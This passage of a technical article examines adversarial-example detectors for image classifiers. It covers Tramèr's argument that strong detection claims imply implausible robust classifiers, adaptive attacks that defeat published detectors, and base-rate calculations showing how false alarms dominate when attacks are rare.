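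1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, return the original classifier's label.
2. Otherwise, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds if the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input and the detector accepts $x$. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the right label.

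The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem is a useful check on detection claims. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 detector of Lorenz and colleagues caught every attacked image and, by the same calculation as before, flagged about 4% of clean ones. The classifier got 6% of clean images wrong. If these figures held against every attack, they would imply a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier at the time had about 79% without extra training data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a similarly implausible breakthrough. Most of their designers hadn't tested them against adaptive attacks.

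### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can include its score $D$ in the attack and maximise

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. InputMFS is logistic regression on magnitudes, so it has a usable gradient. It also ignores phases, so the phase attack of Kim and colleagues should leave it almost nothing to detect. Harder and colleagues leave adaptive attacks as an open question.

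Earlier detectors did badly in such tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors and found that six were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One detector that uses the network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of C&W attacks, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. Attacks that took the detectors into account defeated all ten. Evading the inner-layer detector required perturbations 34% larger, which were still invisible.

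One of the ten detectors relied on a trace much like a spectral one. It used principal component analysis, which describes images as sums of patterns, ordered from most to least by how much the images vary along them. Attacked images of handwritten digits had unusually large contributions from the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero, while the attack changed them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on digits an attacker could avoid it by changing only the first patterns.

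The closest later test is of the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which compares a network's answer with that of a second network that applies a wavelet transform to the image, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. The detector's original results implied that an attack with a budget of 0.01 would succeed at most 9% of the time. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes adaptive attacks that succeeded 91% to 93% of the time at that budget and every time at 0.031. These rates allow the detector false alarms on 5% of clean images. The three other detectors in the study also failed at the larger budget.

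### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these studies test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, but in most applications attacks are probably rare. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is attacked, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images:

- 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

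Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. The same calculation for two of the detectors above gives:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 2% | 1 in 22 |
| InputMFS, PGD on CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 6.2% | 1 in 67 |
| Random forest, AutoAttack on ImageNet, 8/255 | 99.3% | 29% | 1 in 290 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector in the example could flag only about one clean image in 1,050.
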